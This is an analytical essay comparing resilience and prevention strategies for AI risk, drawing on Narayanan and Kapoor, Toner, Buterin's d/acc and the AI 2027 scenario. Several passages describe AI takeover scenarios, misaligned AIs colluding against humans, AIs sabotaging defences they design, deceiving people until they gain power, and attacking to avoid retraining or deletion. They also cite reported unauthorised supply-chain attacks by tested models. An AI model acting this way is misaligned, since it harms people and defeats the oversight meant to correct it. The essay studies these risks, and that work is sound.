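Critics have mostly attacked the first and third premises. A commenter on the LessWrong forum's page for *AI Safety* objected that the main safety proposal is to pause or halt development, and that chalk is a very poor analogy for this. A pause would keep the climber where she is, so the comparison premise fails in that case. Cappelen and colleagues can accept this, since they list a ban on some AI research among the possible consequences of their view. A debate about a related paper bears on optimism. One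 critic argued that people might succeed in aligning very powerful AI, and Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne replied with reasons for doubt, including that AI systems will form goals that conflict with human ones.

The argument, if sound, applies to prevention at least as much as to resilience. Training a model to refuse dangerous requests may let its developer release more powerful versions, whereas an air filter adds nothing to what AI can do. (Advocates of resilience similarly argue that nonproliferation makes the eventual failure worse.) *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (2022) warned that safety work can hasten AI risks, and proposed that researchers report its effects on capabilities alongside its effects on safety. Most resilience measures would do well on that test, but the argument could still apply to them indirectly if coping well with AI's harms attracted more investment and sped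 up development.

### When these mechanisms would apply to AI

Suppressing small harms stores up danger only if something accumulates in the meantime. In many AI risks, nothing does. An engineered virus, for example, doesn't become more contagious when banks stop more fraud. Software flaws could accumulate if companies filter out attacks instead of patching the flaws, leaving more for an attacker who gets past the filter to exploit. Dependence on AI could also accumulate. Hospitals whose AI systems prevent every routine outage may stop practising how to work without them, and a rare failure would then do much more damage. Regular drills with the AI switched off would reduce this danger.

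Moral hazard would mean that developers take more risk because society copes well with harms. This is plausible if resilience lowers their legal costs or the political pressure on them, and if competition has not already pushed them to take as much risk as they can. Governments can weaken the incentive by keeping liability and safety standards in place as society becomes more resilient. US floodplain rules, by contrast, are relaxed for land behind a levee.

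Resilience deprives society of a warning only if the harm it prevents would have led to action and no other evidence could serve as a warning instead. A DNA supplier that blocks a dangerous order can report it, warning governments without an outbreak. OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face incident to both EU regulators and the public. But *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch, 2026) says future incidents may not be reportable under the Act.

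## How resilience and prevention advocates divide AI risks by severity

Narayanan and Kapoor, the best-known advocates of resilience, recommend it for catastrophic risks as well as moderate harms. Their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), written for the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, argues that nonproliferation would make catastrophic risks worse. They therefore reject the division that the critics' argument suggests, with resilience for moderate harms and prevention for catastrophic ones. Other writers divide risks by the type of threat, so they can assign even an attack that kills millions to resilience.

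### Resilience as an answer to catastrophe

Narayanan and Kapoor compare AI to electricity, which took decades to change how factories worked. They expect AI to spread slowly too, because organisations take time to change, and hospitals and other places where mistakes are dangerous are slow to adopt new tools. They think the benefits and risks of AI come mainly from its use, so a sudden jump in what models can do would not necessarily cause a sudden jump in harm.

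Narayanan and Kapoor also think that training models to refuse does little to stop misuse, because the request rarely shows what the output is for. A phishing criminal and a marketing department might both ask for a persuasive email. Email filters and browser warnings work better because they act where the attack arrives. They apply the same reasoning to misaligned AI, since hardening critical infrastructure against human attackers should also protect it against attacks by an AI system. This directly contradicts premise 3, but it assumes that a misaligned AI would attack in much the same ways as people do and not much more skilfully.

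Their definition of resilience covers lowering the chance that a shock leads to harm, as well as limiting the harm. A shock might be the theft of a powerful model or its release for anyone to download. They sort resilience measures into four groups:

1. Protecting the foundations of democracy, such as a free press and fair labour markets.
2. Building the capacity for good policy and defence, for example through research on AI risks, transparency rules and more technical expertise in government.
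3. Defending against AI risks in ways that help whatever AI turns out to be, such as early warning systems, incident reporting, protection for whistleblowers and incentives for software developers to use AI in defence.
4. Spreading AI and control over it more widely, through competition, open model releases, broad access to AI for defence and several regulators instead of one.

Narayanan and Kapoor admit that spreading AI more widely could make a superintelligence harder to control. They still favor spreading it, cautiously, and being ready to change course. That readiness helps little with open models, because nobody can recall a model that thousands of people have downloaded. The policy also fits badly with their principle that governments should prefer measures that do no harm if the assumptions behind them are wrong.

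A free press and fair labour markets may keep a society healthy enough to respond to an emergency, but most of the direct effect on catastrophes would have to come from early warning and defences against particular threats. Narayanan and Kapoor also think that, if AI is a normal technology, inequality, job losses, mass surveillance and the erosion of trust are far more important than catastrophe. Critics are therefore partly right that the two prioritise moderate harms, but wrong that they leave catastrophic risks for others to address.

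### Whether a risk can be too speculative

Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment the most speculative risk they discuss. They call a risk speculative if the true risk may be zero and research could show whether it is. For example, in early 2025, astronomers gave the asteroid YR4 about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032. The asteroid was already either on course or not, and the 2% reflected only how imprecisely astronomers had measured its path. Further observations settled whether it would hit. According to Narayanan and Kapoor, a 10% estimate of nuclear war in the next decade is different because it mostly reflects how unpredictable the future is, and more observations would not remove much of that uncertainty.

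Narayanan and Kapoor think a takeover by misaligned AI fits this definition, because it depends on untested assumptions about how people will build and use AI. In one thought experiment, an AI told to make paperclips uses up the whole world to do so. They reply that a system that took instructions so literally would fail at minor jobs long before anyone trusted it with an important one. For example, developers would soon have to fix a robot that stole paperclips because its owner wanted them quickly. They accept that a more cunning system might behave well until it had gained power, but regard such deception as an engineering problem that developers can work on, partly with the help of AI.

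*AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, from the AI Futures Project, rejects the distinction between speculative risks and others as incoherent. Somebody with perfect foresight would put the chance of nuclear war at 0% or 100%, just as they would for an AI catastrophe, and facts unknown today, such as whether China's leader plans to invade Taiwan soon, could settle much of the question. Estimates of nuclear risk also vary widely. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the middle half of the estimates for a nuclear war before 2050 ran from 16% to 40%, and two groups of skilled forecasters once disagreed by a factor of ten about the yearly risk of dying in one. The AI Futures Project concedes that AI is harder to forecast than nuclear war, but sees this as a matter of degree.

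That objection rules out a sharp boundary, but a weaker version of the distinction is useful because research can settle some questions much sooner than others, which affects when a government should act. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a ban on superintelligence costs 5 units, a catastrophe costs 100, and there is a 10% chance that AI is dangerous enough to cause one. Doing nothing then costs 10 on average, twice as much as an immediate ban. If research costing 1 unit could settle the question in time, governments would need the ban in only 10% of cases, and the average cost would fall to 1.5. But if the research has a 50% chance of finishing too late, the average cost is 6.25, which is worse than banning immediately. Waiting for research is better than an immediate ban only if the research has more than about a 63% chance of finishing in time.

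So when a risk is speculative, that is a good reason to study it urgently, as astronomers did with YR4, rather than rank it last. The AI Futures Project makes a similar point with COVID-19. On 3 March 2020, the economist Tyler Cowen described a dispute between people who extrapolated the growth of cases and people who trusted the usual low rate of disasters. The second group considered a global pandemic too speculative to worry about, and one arrived within weeks. The AI Futures Project acknowledges that other scares have come to nothing, such as the panic over Halley's Comet in 1910. It objects that Narayanan and Kapoor treat great uncertainty as if it were evidence of safety, and it cites Taleb's warning that policy-makers already underestimate black swans.

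### Policy without probabilities

Narayanan and Kapoor also object to basing policy on any numerical probability of AI catastrophe. An insurer can estimate the chance of a car accident from past accidents, and a poker player can calculate the odds from the rules of the game. There is no record of similar events or precise model for AI catastrophe, so the estimates are personal judgements that often differ by orders of magnitude. The effects of policies are also uncertain, and it may not even be clear whether a policy raises or lowers the risk. Narayanan and Kapoor think nonproliferation might raise it.

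Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that it is illegitimate for a liberal state to restrict people's freedom on the basis of beliefs that reasonable people can reject. Funding air filters requires no agreement about superintelligence, whereas requiring a licence to build AI models does. The AI Futures Project replies that Narayanan and Kapoor apply these standards unevenly. It argues that they want governments to act on AI's erosion of social trust, although there is no precise model of that either, and that rules against biased AI also rest on beliefs that some people reject.

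The objection to made-up precision is fair, but a government's decisions imply probabilities even if it doesn't state them, and stating them at least lets other people dispute them. Suppose that releasing powerful open models brings 1 unit of benefit if AI stays a normal technology and 1,000 units of harm if it leads to a superintelligence that nobody can control. The release is then worthwhile only if the chance of the harmful case is below about 0.1%. Anyone who supports the release has in effect judged the chance to be that low, or the harm to be smaller.

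### An attacker of a different class

The AI Futures Project uses a joke by the computer scientist James Mickens to show why ordinary defences might fail. Mickens divides attackers into Mossad (Israel's intelligence service) and everyone else. A good password and some caution with strange emails will usually stop everyone else, but they won't stop Mossad, which in the joke can replace a target's phone with a piece of uranium shaped like a phone.

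In everyday cybersecurity, defenders assume that they can trust their own tools, that attackers will spend limited effort on each target, and that the law will still be there to punish attackers. A hostile superintelligence might violate all three assumptions. Intelligence services, which face opponents like Mossad, put great effort into checking that their own agents are not working for the enemy. The AI Futures Project sees alignment as the equivalent for AI, and would rather avoid creating a hostile superintelligence than rely on better defenses against one. It also warns that AI defenders may not help if they are misaligned themselves. In one of its scenarios, American and Chinese systems that are supposed to guard against each other make a deal instead.

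The analogy is persuasive about what would happen if such an attacker existed, but it gives no reason to expect one. The two sides disagree on the factual question of whether one will exist. In 2025, the AI Futures Project expected AI to begin improving itself within two to ten years and to end up far more capable than people. Narayanan and Kapoor think people are already close to the limit of performance in many tasks where chance plays a large part. They predicted that AI would not do meaningfully better than trained teams of people at forecasting political events, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. The AI Futures Project replied that human forecasting has improved repeatedly since the 1980s, so there is no reason to put the limit at today's best teams. AI systems have since roughly caught up with professional forecasters, so the prediction about forecasting will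 hold only if they don't become meaningfully better than that.

They also disagree about how carefully people will adopt AI. In July 2025, Grok, the chatbot of the social network X, began calling itself "MechaHitler" after an update that its developer had not tested. The developer briefly took it down, and millions of people kept asking it factual questions afterwards. The AI Futures Project takes this as evidence that the least cautious organisations determine how fast AI spreads. The incident is a good counterexample to the idea that a badly behaved system will fail an early test and disappear, but it is weaker evidence about power stations and weapons, where operators have more to lose from a mistake.

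The two sides agree on much of what governments should do now, including transparency rules, incident reporting, whistleblower protection and international cooperation. The AI Futures Project describes Narayanan and Kapoor as perhaps 75% allies and 25% opponents. Its plans also include controls that help contain AI near human level, because these could allow more time to solve alignment before more capable systems arrive.

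### What nonproliferation can buy

In *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (May 2026), the journalist Derek Thompson praised *AI as Normal Technology* and asked what would follow if it was wrong. He accepted that AI's effects on jobs and growth had been normal so far, but he thought its risks were not, since AI can develop dangerous abilities that even its developers do not expect. He thought this could justify stopping companies from selling products that are too dangerous. Kapoor and Narayanan replied the same month in a second essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute.

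They call a government intervention extraordinary to the extent that it restricts an activity before anyone has shown harm, burdens companies rather than the people who misuse their products, and bypasses the normal legislative process. They don't rule out such measures but want stronger reasons for them, especially when resilience could address the same risk.

Kapoor and Narayanan also argue that nonproliferation is brittle in practice. Controls on nuclear weapons work fairly well because enriched uranium is hard to obtain, whereas the methods for building AI are widely known. If a country relies on keeping AI from people who would misuse it, a leaked model or a cheaper training method can undo the whole policy. Kapoor and Narayanan estimate that publicly available models trail the most advanced ones by a few months at most, so nonproliferation can delay access only by that long. This estimate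 reflects fairly mild controls, such as the current American limits on chip exports. Stricter controls might delay access for longer, but they think these would require licences for AI models, limits on who can use them, and perhaps government control over which research people can publish.

Kapoor and Narayanan point to automated tools for finding software flaws as a precedent for resilience. These tools have found flaws better than unaided people for years and are free to download, but they have helped defenders more than attackers, partly because defenders have better access to their own systems. Kapoor and Narayanan admit that earlier transitions were painful. When malicious programs first spread across the internet, 15-year-olds could bring down leading shopping sites and search engines.

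Like car safety, this precedent best supports resilience for harms that a society can survive while it learns. For biology, Kapoor and Narayanan would start now. Besides screening DNA orders, they would track dangerous materials and ask trusted experts to look for gaps by trying to make dangerous compounds with AI's help.

They also explain why governments have done so little to build resilience. It requires lawmakers, several agencies, hospitals and utilities to work together over years, while a president can restrict a handful of companies with one order. Governments may therefore choose nonproliferation because it is easier to start, even if it achieves less. But this explanation also weakens their case for resilience, because a policy that depends on unusually competent government may never be carried out well. Any comparison of the two policies has to consider how real governments would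 run each one.

### Delay as time to prepare

Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, combines the two approaches. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, she agrees that AI could soon help terrorists attack power grids or make new biological weapons, that some will try, and that a single successful attack could kill millions. But she doesn't think governments can keep the necessary AI from terrorists indefinitely.

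Training the most advanced AI model becomes more expensive every year, while matching any fixed level of ability becomes cheaper. A task that once required a world-class computing cluster can often run on a high-end gaming chip a couple of years later. Governments can track who is building the most advanced systems because these need enormous numbers of chips. But the level of ability needed to help a novice make smallpox is fixed, so ever smaller computers will reach it. Toner compares this to a world where nuclear weapons needed less and less uranium, until inspectors had to watch everyone with a large plot of land because soil contains traces of it.

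Toner's "adaptation buffer" begins when researchers can clearly see a dangerous ability coming and ends when anybody can obtain it. Toner says governments should use this time to prepare for attackers who have the ability, for instance by strengthening the defences of infrastructure, stockpiling protective equipment and developing vaccines that work against whole families of viruses. Like Bernardi and colleagues, Toner assumes that AI will eventually spread. But Toner also favours short delays before companies release open models, and better forecasts of what models will soon be able to do, because both lengthen the buffer.

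Suppose hospitals need 24 months to protect themselves against a new kind of attack. Researchers spot the danger 6 months before any model can help carry out the attack, and open models can help 9 months after that. This gives hospitals 15 months to prepare and leaves them exposed for the other 9. If the chance of a catastrophic attack is 2% in each exposed month, the total chance is about 17%. Holding back open models for another 3 months or spotting the danger 3 months earlier would lower it to about 11%. Neither helps if hospitals start preparing only after the first attack.

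A few months can therefore be valuable if somebody uses them. Kapoor and Narayanan partly agree because they think testing models before release could give defenders more time. But the buffers may already be ending. Toner cites OpenAI's tests of Deep Research, launched in February 2025, which suggested that the company's models were close to helping novices create known biological threats. If open models followed the usual 3 to 12 months later, that buffer would have ended by now.

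Toner acknowledges that if AI advances so fast that several new threats arrive within a few years, the buffers may be too short to prevent catastrophe. Toner also excludes AI takeover from this approach, and is much less confident that adapting over time would work against it, because people have long experience with dangerous tools in the wrong hands but none with machines more capable than themselves.

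### Prevention before everything else

Those who consider extinction likely put prevention first. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that developers grow AI systems through training and don't understand the result well enough to give it reliable goals. They want an international halt before anybody builds a superintelligence. Krueger also wants a ban, and calls other efforts at resilience meaningless if humanity goes extinct.

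Krueger's claim is too strong if taken literally. If the chance of extinction is 50%, a resilience programme that saves 100,000 lives in a world that survives still saves 50,000 in expectation, and any lives it saves before the catastrophe count in full. But lowering the probability of extinction by 1 in 160,000 saves as many lives in expectation. A campaign for a ban therefore needs only a very small chance of success to match a large resilience programme, as long as it doesn't raise the risk in some other way.

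Some people who put prevention first still want resilience later. An essay published by the Imagining the Digital Future Center (2026) concludes that survival probably depends on countries cooperating to restrict AI that can outthink people, until alignment research catches up. It argues that people's resilience will matter only after that. The delay it proposes would give researchers time to make the technology safe, whereas Toner's would give society time to prepare for a technology that will spread anyway.

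The positions differ mainly in the kind of attacker they expect resilience to stop.

| Position | What resilience can handle | Where it stops | Why |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Narayanan and Kapoor | Accidents, misuse and misaligned AI, including catastrophes | No fixed limit, but wider access to AI could backfire with a superintelligence | Attacks have to pass through systems that people can defend |
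| Toner | Misuse by people, including attacks that could kill millions | Takeover by AI, or misuse if AI advances too fast | People have no experience with machines more capable than themselves |
| AI Futures Project | Threats from people and from AI near human level | Hostile superintelligence | It could get round ordinary defences |
| Krueger | Part of the risk | Extinction | Measures short of a ban leave the risk unacceptably high |
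| Yudkowsky and Soares | Harms from AI that is weaker than people | Superintelligence | Nobody would survive to recover |

Except for Narayanan and Kapoor, these writers all stop relying on resilience only at superintelligence or extinction, well beyond moderate harms. Toner would still rely mainly on resilience against a pandemic that a terrorist made with AI, even though it could kill hundreds of millions of people. The claim that resilience is only for moderate harms therefore poorly describes what most of these writers believe, although it may be right about what resilience can achieve.

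### Where money and effort go

Much of the new money for resilience comes from AI developers and the organisations around them. The OpenAI Foundation, OpenAI's nonprofit arm, made AI resilience one of its first three priority programmes. Wojciech Zaremba, a co-founder of OpenAI, moved to the foundation in March 2026 to run the programme. In June, he announced in *Resilience in the age of AI* that the foundation was finalising more than $130 million in grants. The foundation also expects to spend $25 billion on resilience and medical research combined in the coming years, but has not said how much each will receive.

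The programme has four initial areas: biology, cybersecurity, the safety of AI models, and AI's effects on young people. Research on model safety is prevention, and the harms to young people are mostly moderate. The biology work is the most likely to affect catastrophic risk, since Zaremba gives priority to measures that work against any pathogen, such as protective equipment and cleaner indoor air. The programme's total funding is therefore a poor guide to how much goes to resilience against catastrophes.

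*OpenAI's quiet co-founder steps out* (Heath, 2026) quotes Zaremba as saying in an interview, "There is no way to align fire." He argues that society has to be resilient to the outcomes instead. The comparison suits misuse better than misalignment, because a fire has no goals and doesn't try to evade firefighters. Zaremba in effect accepts this in his own post, where he warns that models could deceive people and calls alignment critical. In *AI 161 Part 2 Every Debate on AI*, a critic on the LessWrong forum complained that the foundation was spending mostly on generic good causes and never mentioning that AI might kill everyone. In September, the foundation added Paul Christiano, a prominent alignment researcher, to its board, which suggests that it does not regard alignment as a side issue.

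OpenAI committed $1 billion to cyberdefence in September (The Straits Times, *OpenAI commits US$1 billion to cyberdefence effort amid AI safety scrutiny*, 2026). It will offer AI tools, training and technical help to operators of essential services, starting in the United States. In October, Britain put £100 million into a laboratory for AI and biosecurity (Stan, *UK funds £100m AI biosecurity lab with OpenAI and Anthropic*, 2026). OpenAI and Anthropic contributed up to £200 million more in credits and access to their models, not cash. Britain's £100 million is 25 times the UK AI Security Institute's earlier seed grants for protecting societal systems.

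Some of these programmes combine resilience with limits on access. OpenAI's *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense* describes a scheme that gives vetted developers and US government partners a specialised biology model to help them prepare for outbreaks, while keeping it from the general public. The scheme is close to what Toner recommends, and it works as long as nobody releases an equally capable model without such limits.

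As a preventive step, Anthropic has delayed pretraining its next model, the first and longest stage of training, by at least six weeks, from November to January, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced on 30 November 2026. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay, which was meant to improve alignment and the security of the model's weights. Rojas (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that the company also moved more than 100 technical employees from advancing its models to alignment and other projects. Independent safety research has much less money. Redwood Research, a nonprofit that investigated the Hugging Face breach, runs on a $36 million grant, and Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, reported in September that the next wave of this funding depended on two AI companies' stock-market listings.

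*Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei calling six weeks very substantial in a race where leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Six weeks is about half of a three-month lead, and between a tenth and a quarter of the 6 to 12 months by which Amodei thinks American companies lead Chinese ones at most. If competitors carry on, dangerous abilities may arrive almost as soon as before, from a company that spent less time on safety. Amodei has also called for government guardrails, and OpenAI has echoed the call, according to *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026). Rules that applied to every developer would remove the disadvantage of slowing down alone.

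## Whether defensive technology can stop a superintelligent attacker

Vitalik Buterin is one of the few advocates of resilience who think it could help even against a hostile superintelligence. His November 2023 essay *My techno-optimism* sets out a programme he calls defensive acceleration, or d/acc. He wants society to speed up technologies that favour defence over attack. One of his examples of defence having the advantage is Switzerland, whose mountains made it hard to conquer and helped its people govern themselves. The "d" also stands for decentralisation and democracy, because whoever controls a centralised defence can turn it against everyone else. The programme covers physical infrastructure, disease, cybersecurity and the quality of public information.

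Buterin returned to the idea in January 2025, in *d/acc: one year later*, after people objected that superintelligence might arrive within a few years, before the defences were ready. He accepted that building defences might not be enough in that case, and proposed legal liability for harm from AI. If that proved too weak, he proposed controls on industrial-scale AI chips that could cut the world's available computing power by 90–99% for a year or two. So d/acc includes some prevention, though most of it is resilience.

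### The AI 2027 scenario

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) describes in detail a catastrophe that Buterin used to test his ideas. It is an attempt by the AI Futures Project, which Daniel Kokotajlo runs, to predict how superintelligence might arrive. In the scenario, a leading American company automates its AI research during 2027 and has a superintelligence by the end of the year. In one of the two endings, the company slows down and makes its AI safe. In the other, it keeps racing against China, wrongly believes that its AI is aligned, and persuades the government to trust it. In mid-2030 the AI kills nearly everyone with engineered pathogens that have spread unnoticed, then uses drones to kill the survivors, including people in bunkers.

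In *My response to AI 2027*, Buterin (2025) objects that the scenario gives the leading AI enormous powers while everyone else's defences stay roughly as they are today. Yet the same scenario includes cures for cancer and ageing by 2029. Buterin argues that if the strongest AI can cover fields and forests with factories by 2030, the second strongest should be able to install sensors, lamps and air filters in buildings. He mostly leaves aside whether superintelligence will arrive on the scenario's timeline or be misaligned.

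Kokotajlo denies the contradiction in comments on *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, 2025), a copy of the essay that he posted to the LessWrong forum. The new technologies exist in the scenario, but nearly all come from the leading AIs, which by then have bought, partnered with or crushed their competitors. The disagreement is therefore more about who could build defensive technology than about what it could do.

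### Airborne disease

Biology is the most important test because the scenario's AI kills most people by biological means and many people in the industry fear something similar. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reports that almost all the AI leaders it asks in private say their greatest worry is a deadly pathogen that spreads too silently, widely and quickly to stop. Axios calls this plausible rather than likely.

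Buterin would combine three kinds of defence. Filters, ventilation and germ-killing ultraviolet lamps would clean the air. Sensors would tell people within hours that they were infected, and would look for unfamiliar genetic sequences in the environment. Treatments would strengthen the immune system, at first just in the airways. As a rough guide, he suggests that cleaner air would cut transmission 4-fold, early warnings 3-fold and immune measures 1.5-fold. If the effects multiply, the total is

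4 × 3 × 1.5 = 18.

Epidemiologists usually put R, the average number of people each case infects, at 12 to 18 for measles in a population without immunity. An 18-fold cut would lower it to between 0.67 and 1, just enough to make outbreaks die out. But Buterin's full range is 10-fold to 20-fold, and measles would still spread after a 10-fold cut. His figures are guesses about what the technology could do. The 4-fold overall cut for air is also demanding, since even perfect filters would have to cover the places where 75% of transmission happens.

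The effects multiply only if each defence prevents the same share of infections whether or not the others are in place. Suppose that 70% of transmission happens in public buildings and 30% at home. Clean air in public buildings cuts transmission there 10-fold, and a warning keeps every infected person at home. Clean air alone then reduces total transmission 2.7-fold, and the warning alone reduces it 3.3-fold. Together they also reduce it 3.3-fold, rather than 9-fold, because once infected people stay at home, there are no infections left in public buildings for clean air to prevent. Filters in homes would avoid this overlap.

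Gaps in coverage matter too, especially if the same people lack every defence. The table shows R with all three defences in place, assuming that people mix evenly and that each defence reduces how much an infected person spreads the disease.

| Coverage | Total reduction | R, starting from 15 | R, starting from 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Everybody has all three defences | 18-fold | 0.8 | 0.2 |
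| Each defence misses a separate, random 10% of people | 11-fold | 1.4 | 0.3 |
| All three miss the same 10% of people | 6.7-fold | 2.3 | 0.5 |

Buterin's argument works well for a disease with an R of 3, which any of these versions would stop. For a disease as contagious as measles, it works only with nearly complete coverage. People without defences also probably wouldn't mix evenly with everyone else. If they lived mostly among themselves, R in their communities would stay close to its original level.

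An intelligent attacker could also try to design a pathogen that the sensors miss. Without early warnings, the other two defences cut transmission sixfold at best, which lowers an R of 3 to 0.5 but an R of 15 only to 2.5.

An R below 1 still allows some spread. At 0.83, each person the attacker infects directly leads to about six cases in total, so an attack that began with many infections could kill a great many people, though far from everyone. Buterin acknowledges this and describes an all-out biological war with an AI as extremely dangerous, but he claims the attack would be unlikely to wipe out humanity cleanly. Kokotajlo partly agrees. He expects real events to be messier than the scenario, which he and his colleagues kept simple to save words, but still thinks humanity would probably lose.

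Abram Demski, an AI safety researcher, objected that rebutting each method of attack in turn proves little, because a superintelligence would probably choose a better method than any that people can think of. The AI Futures Project made a similar point when it compared a superintelligence with Mossad. Demski's objection is a good reason not to rely on defences tailored to the plot of *AI 2027*, but it is weaker against general defences. Clean air, for example, would hinder any airborne pathogen, including those nobody has imagined, though it would do nothing against the mosquito-sized drones that *AI 2027* forecasts from 2029 onwards.

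### Cybersecurity

Buterin expects that defenders will be able to keep attackers out in the long run, though many people in computer security assume that attackers will always find a way in. If everyone has AI tools that find software flaws, developers can use them to find and remove flaws before releasing a program. He also points to a falling rate of errors in the best-written code, although the figures come from a survey that an AI tool compiled. He expects flaws to persist in unimportant software and wherever developers have trouble specifying what they want a program to do, but he thinks neither exception has to apply to the systems that keep people alive.

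Fixing software flaws before an attacker can exploit them works only if the defender's tools are almost as good as the attacker's. Suppose a program has 200 serious flaws, and the developer's AI finds and fixes 180. An attacker with the same AI will find few, if any, of the remaining flaws, but one whose AI can find 190 of the original 200 will have at least ten ways in. Formal verification, in which a computer checks a mathematical proof that a program meets its specification, would help even against a stronger attacker, because the attacker can't exploit errors that the proof has ruled out. But the specification can be wrong, and the proof doesn't cover faulty hardware or a bribed employee.

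The latest test results favour attackers. In *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) describes testing OpenAI's models on a simulated company network called Zero Energy. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* that AISI spent five months designing, building and securing the network with a security firm, and followed many of the recommended practices for defence. Unlike AISI's earlier networks, Zero Energy had no deliberate weak path for models to find. GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on all 12 runs, with a median cost of $168 and a median time of 15.4 hours. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs that finished, and the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

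As recently as April, AISI had reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete an attack on a small, weakly defended network, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. The institute's chief executive said he and his colleagues had expected Zero Energy to hold out much longer.

The test was easier than a real attack in some ways. OpenAI's usual safeguards were off, nobody was defending the network while the models worked, and a setup error gave the models more initial access than AISI intended. Results on real software are also less one-sided. In *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, an evaluation by the security company Irregular, GPT-6 Astra solved 39% of the hard challenges, compared with 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and neither solved any in the most difficult class.

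Zero Energy is strong evidence against relying on today's standard defences, but it doesn't test Buterin's long-run claim, because the defenders had not first used an equally capable model to find and repair the weaknesses. A fairer test would give GPT-6.2 Astra a few weeks to secure the network before another copy attacked it. If the attacker still succeeded every time, that would be strong evidence against Buterin's claim.

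### Persuasion

Defences are useless if an AI convinces people that they don't need them. To protect people from a superhuman persuader, Buterin suggests that they get information from many independent sources and that each person have an AI that runs on their own device, is loyal to them and warns them of manipulation. A Taiwanese app that checks messages for scams and rumours on the user's phone is an early version of such an AI. Equipping everyone before 2030 would be very hard, so Buterin would start with politicians, civil servants and programmers at important companies, many of whom already consult several AI systems.

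Buterin hopes that a personal AI slightly weaker than the persuader could still expose its tricks. Kokotajlo answers that nobody in *AI 2027* has such an AI that they can trust. The Chinese AI is also misaligned, and American leaders would rightly refuse to rely on it. Later in the discussion, Lukas Finnveden doubts that people could still judge arguments between AIs about which of them is misaligned once the AIs are far more capable than people. A scam detector is easy to check because the victim eventually notices the missing money, but somebody who trusted the wrong superintelligence might not find out until it was too late.

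### Preconditions and deterrence

Buterin lists three conditions for his defences to work on a large scale. Local authorities outside the leading AI's control must run physical security. That AI must be unable to hack everyone else's defences at once, and it must not dominate public information so completely that nobody wants to defend themselves. He thinks the first condition may or may not hold, and that pessimists are too quick to give up on the other two.

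The three conditions are not independent, because an AI with a long enough lead could defeat all of them. If each had an independent 70% chance of holding, all three would hold 34% of the time. If they always held or failed together, all three would hold 70% of the time, but if one failed, no other would remain as a backup.

Even if all three hold, Kokotajlo thinks they would only prevent a sudden defeat. France, for example, might protect its power grid from hacking and still lose a war against robot armies from American and Chinese factories. He accepts Buterin's case that the first strike would fail, but not that humanity would win.

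Buterin replies that defences could deter an AI that already has a powerful position, because it might not risk an attack that was likely to fail even partly. Suppose that it gets 90% of what it wants by staying peaceful, all of it after a successful attack and nothing after a failed one. Attacking then makes sense only if the chance of success is above 90%, so defences that stopped one attack in five would be enough to deter it. Defences far too weak to win a war could therefore still prevent one, reducing the number of attacks as well as their size.

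Deterrence is much weaker against an AI with little to lose. If the AI expects people to retrain or delete it soon, it may get only 10% of what it wants by staying peaceful, so any chance of success above 10% would justify an attack. Deterrence also requires that a partly failed attack leave the AI worse off, which depends on survivors being able to retaliate. And the AI could wait until it controls more factories and weapons. If that raised its chance of success from 60% to 95%, deterrence would only have delayed the attack.

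### Whether any strong AI would be on humanity's side

Most of Buterin's proposals rely on somebody other than the attacker having a powerful AI that does what people want. Kokotajlo thinks there may be no such AI, because the first superintelligences could all be misaligned and could use their lead to stop rivals from appearing. He would feel better if several American companies stayed within three months of one another, but at least one would still need an aligned AI. He expects that a company that took the time to make its AI safe would fall more than three months behind.

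Having more companies would help only if they made different mistakes, just as combining safeguards helps only if they don't all fail together. Demski expects them to make the same mistakes because they train their models with similar methods and data.

Some recent findings fit that worry. AISI reported in September 2026 that GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised supply-chain attacks, which reach a target through software it depends on, more often in simulations than OpenAI's previous models did. In October it published an investigation of why Anthropic's Mythos 5 had pursued such an attack during AISI's testing. Leading models from two competing companies have therefore misbehaved in a similar way. This suggests that competition alone doesn't produce a trustworthy model, though the behaviour is far short of a shared plan to take over.

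Demski also pointed out that the leading AIs would design the defences. If one defence stood in the way of a takeover, they could deliberately fail to invent it or produce a poor version. Tom Davidson, who studies how quickly AI could transform the economy, replied that such sabotage might give them away. Developers could ask human experts and the AI separately for the 50 most promising defences, and treat any good idea the AI left out as a warning sign. Kokotajlo thought that few people at the company would be suspicious enough to insist. An AI could fund many impressive defensive projects while neglecting the one that mattered, and nobody could prove bad intent.

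Demski's objection is strong against Buterin's more futuristic suggestions, such as a wearable device that makes and injects treatments on the spot. It hardly applies to filters, ventilation and ultraviolet lamps, which people can design and test now without help from a superintelligence.

If several powerful AIs were misaligned, they might also fail to cooperate with one another. Finnveden expects them to join forces against humanity and divide the gains. Davidson asked why one of them wouldn't instead betray the others to humans, who can offer rewards through courts and contracts that humans have reasons to honour. Another commenter, Thane Ruthenis, thought the AI would break any such deal as soon as it no longer needed people. In the happier ending of *AI 2027*, the American AI makes a similar bargain, getting its misaligned Chinese rival to cooperate in exchange for resources in deep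 space. But in that scenario, the side acting for humans already has the stronger AI.

### Months of lag and years of deployment

Kokotajlo fears that trustworthy AIs six months behind a hostile one would lose. Davidson thinks a six-month lag might not matter much, because large physical projects take years, including both the defences and any factories and robots an AI would need for a takeover.

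Whether he is right depends on three lengths of time. Let L be the time by which the best trustworthy AI trails the most dangerous one, D the time it takes to deploy the defences, and A the time the dangerous AI needs to prepare its attack. If defenders begin when their own AI is good enough to help, they finish in time only if

L + D < A.

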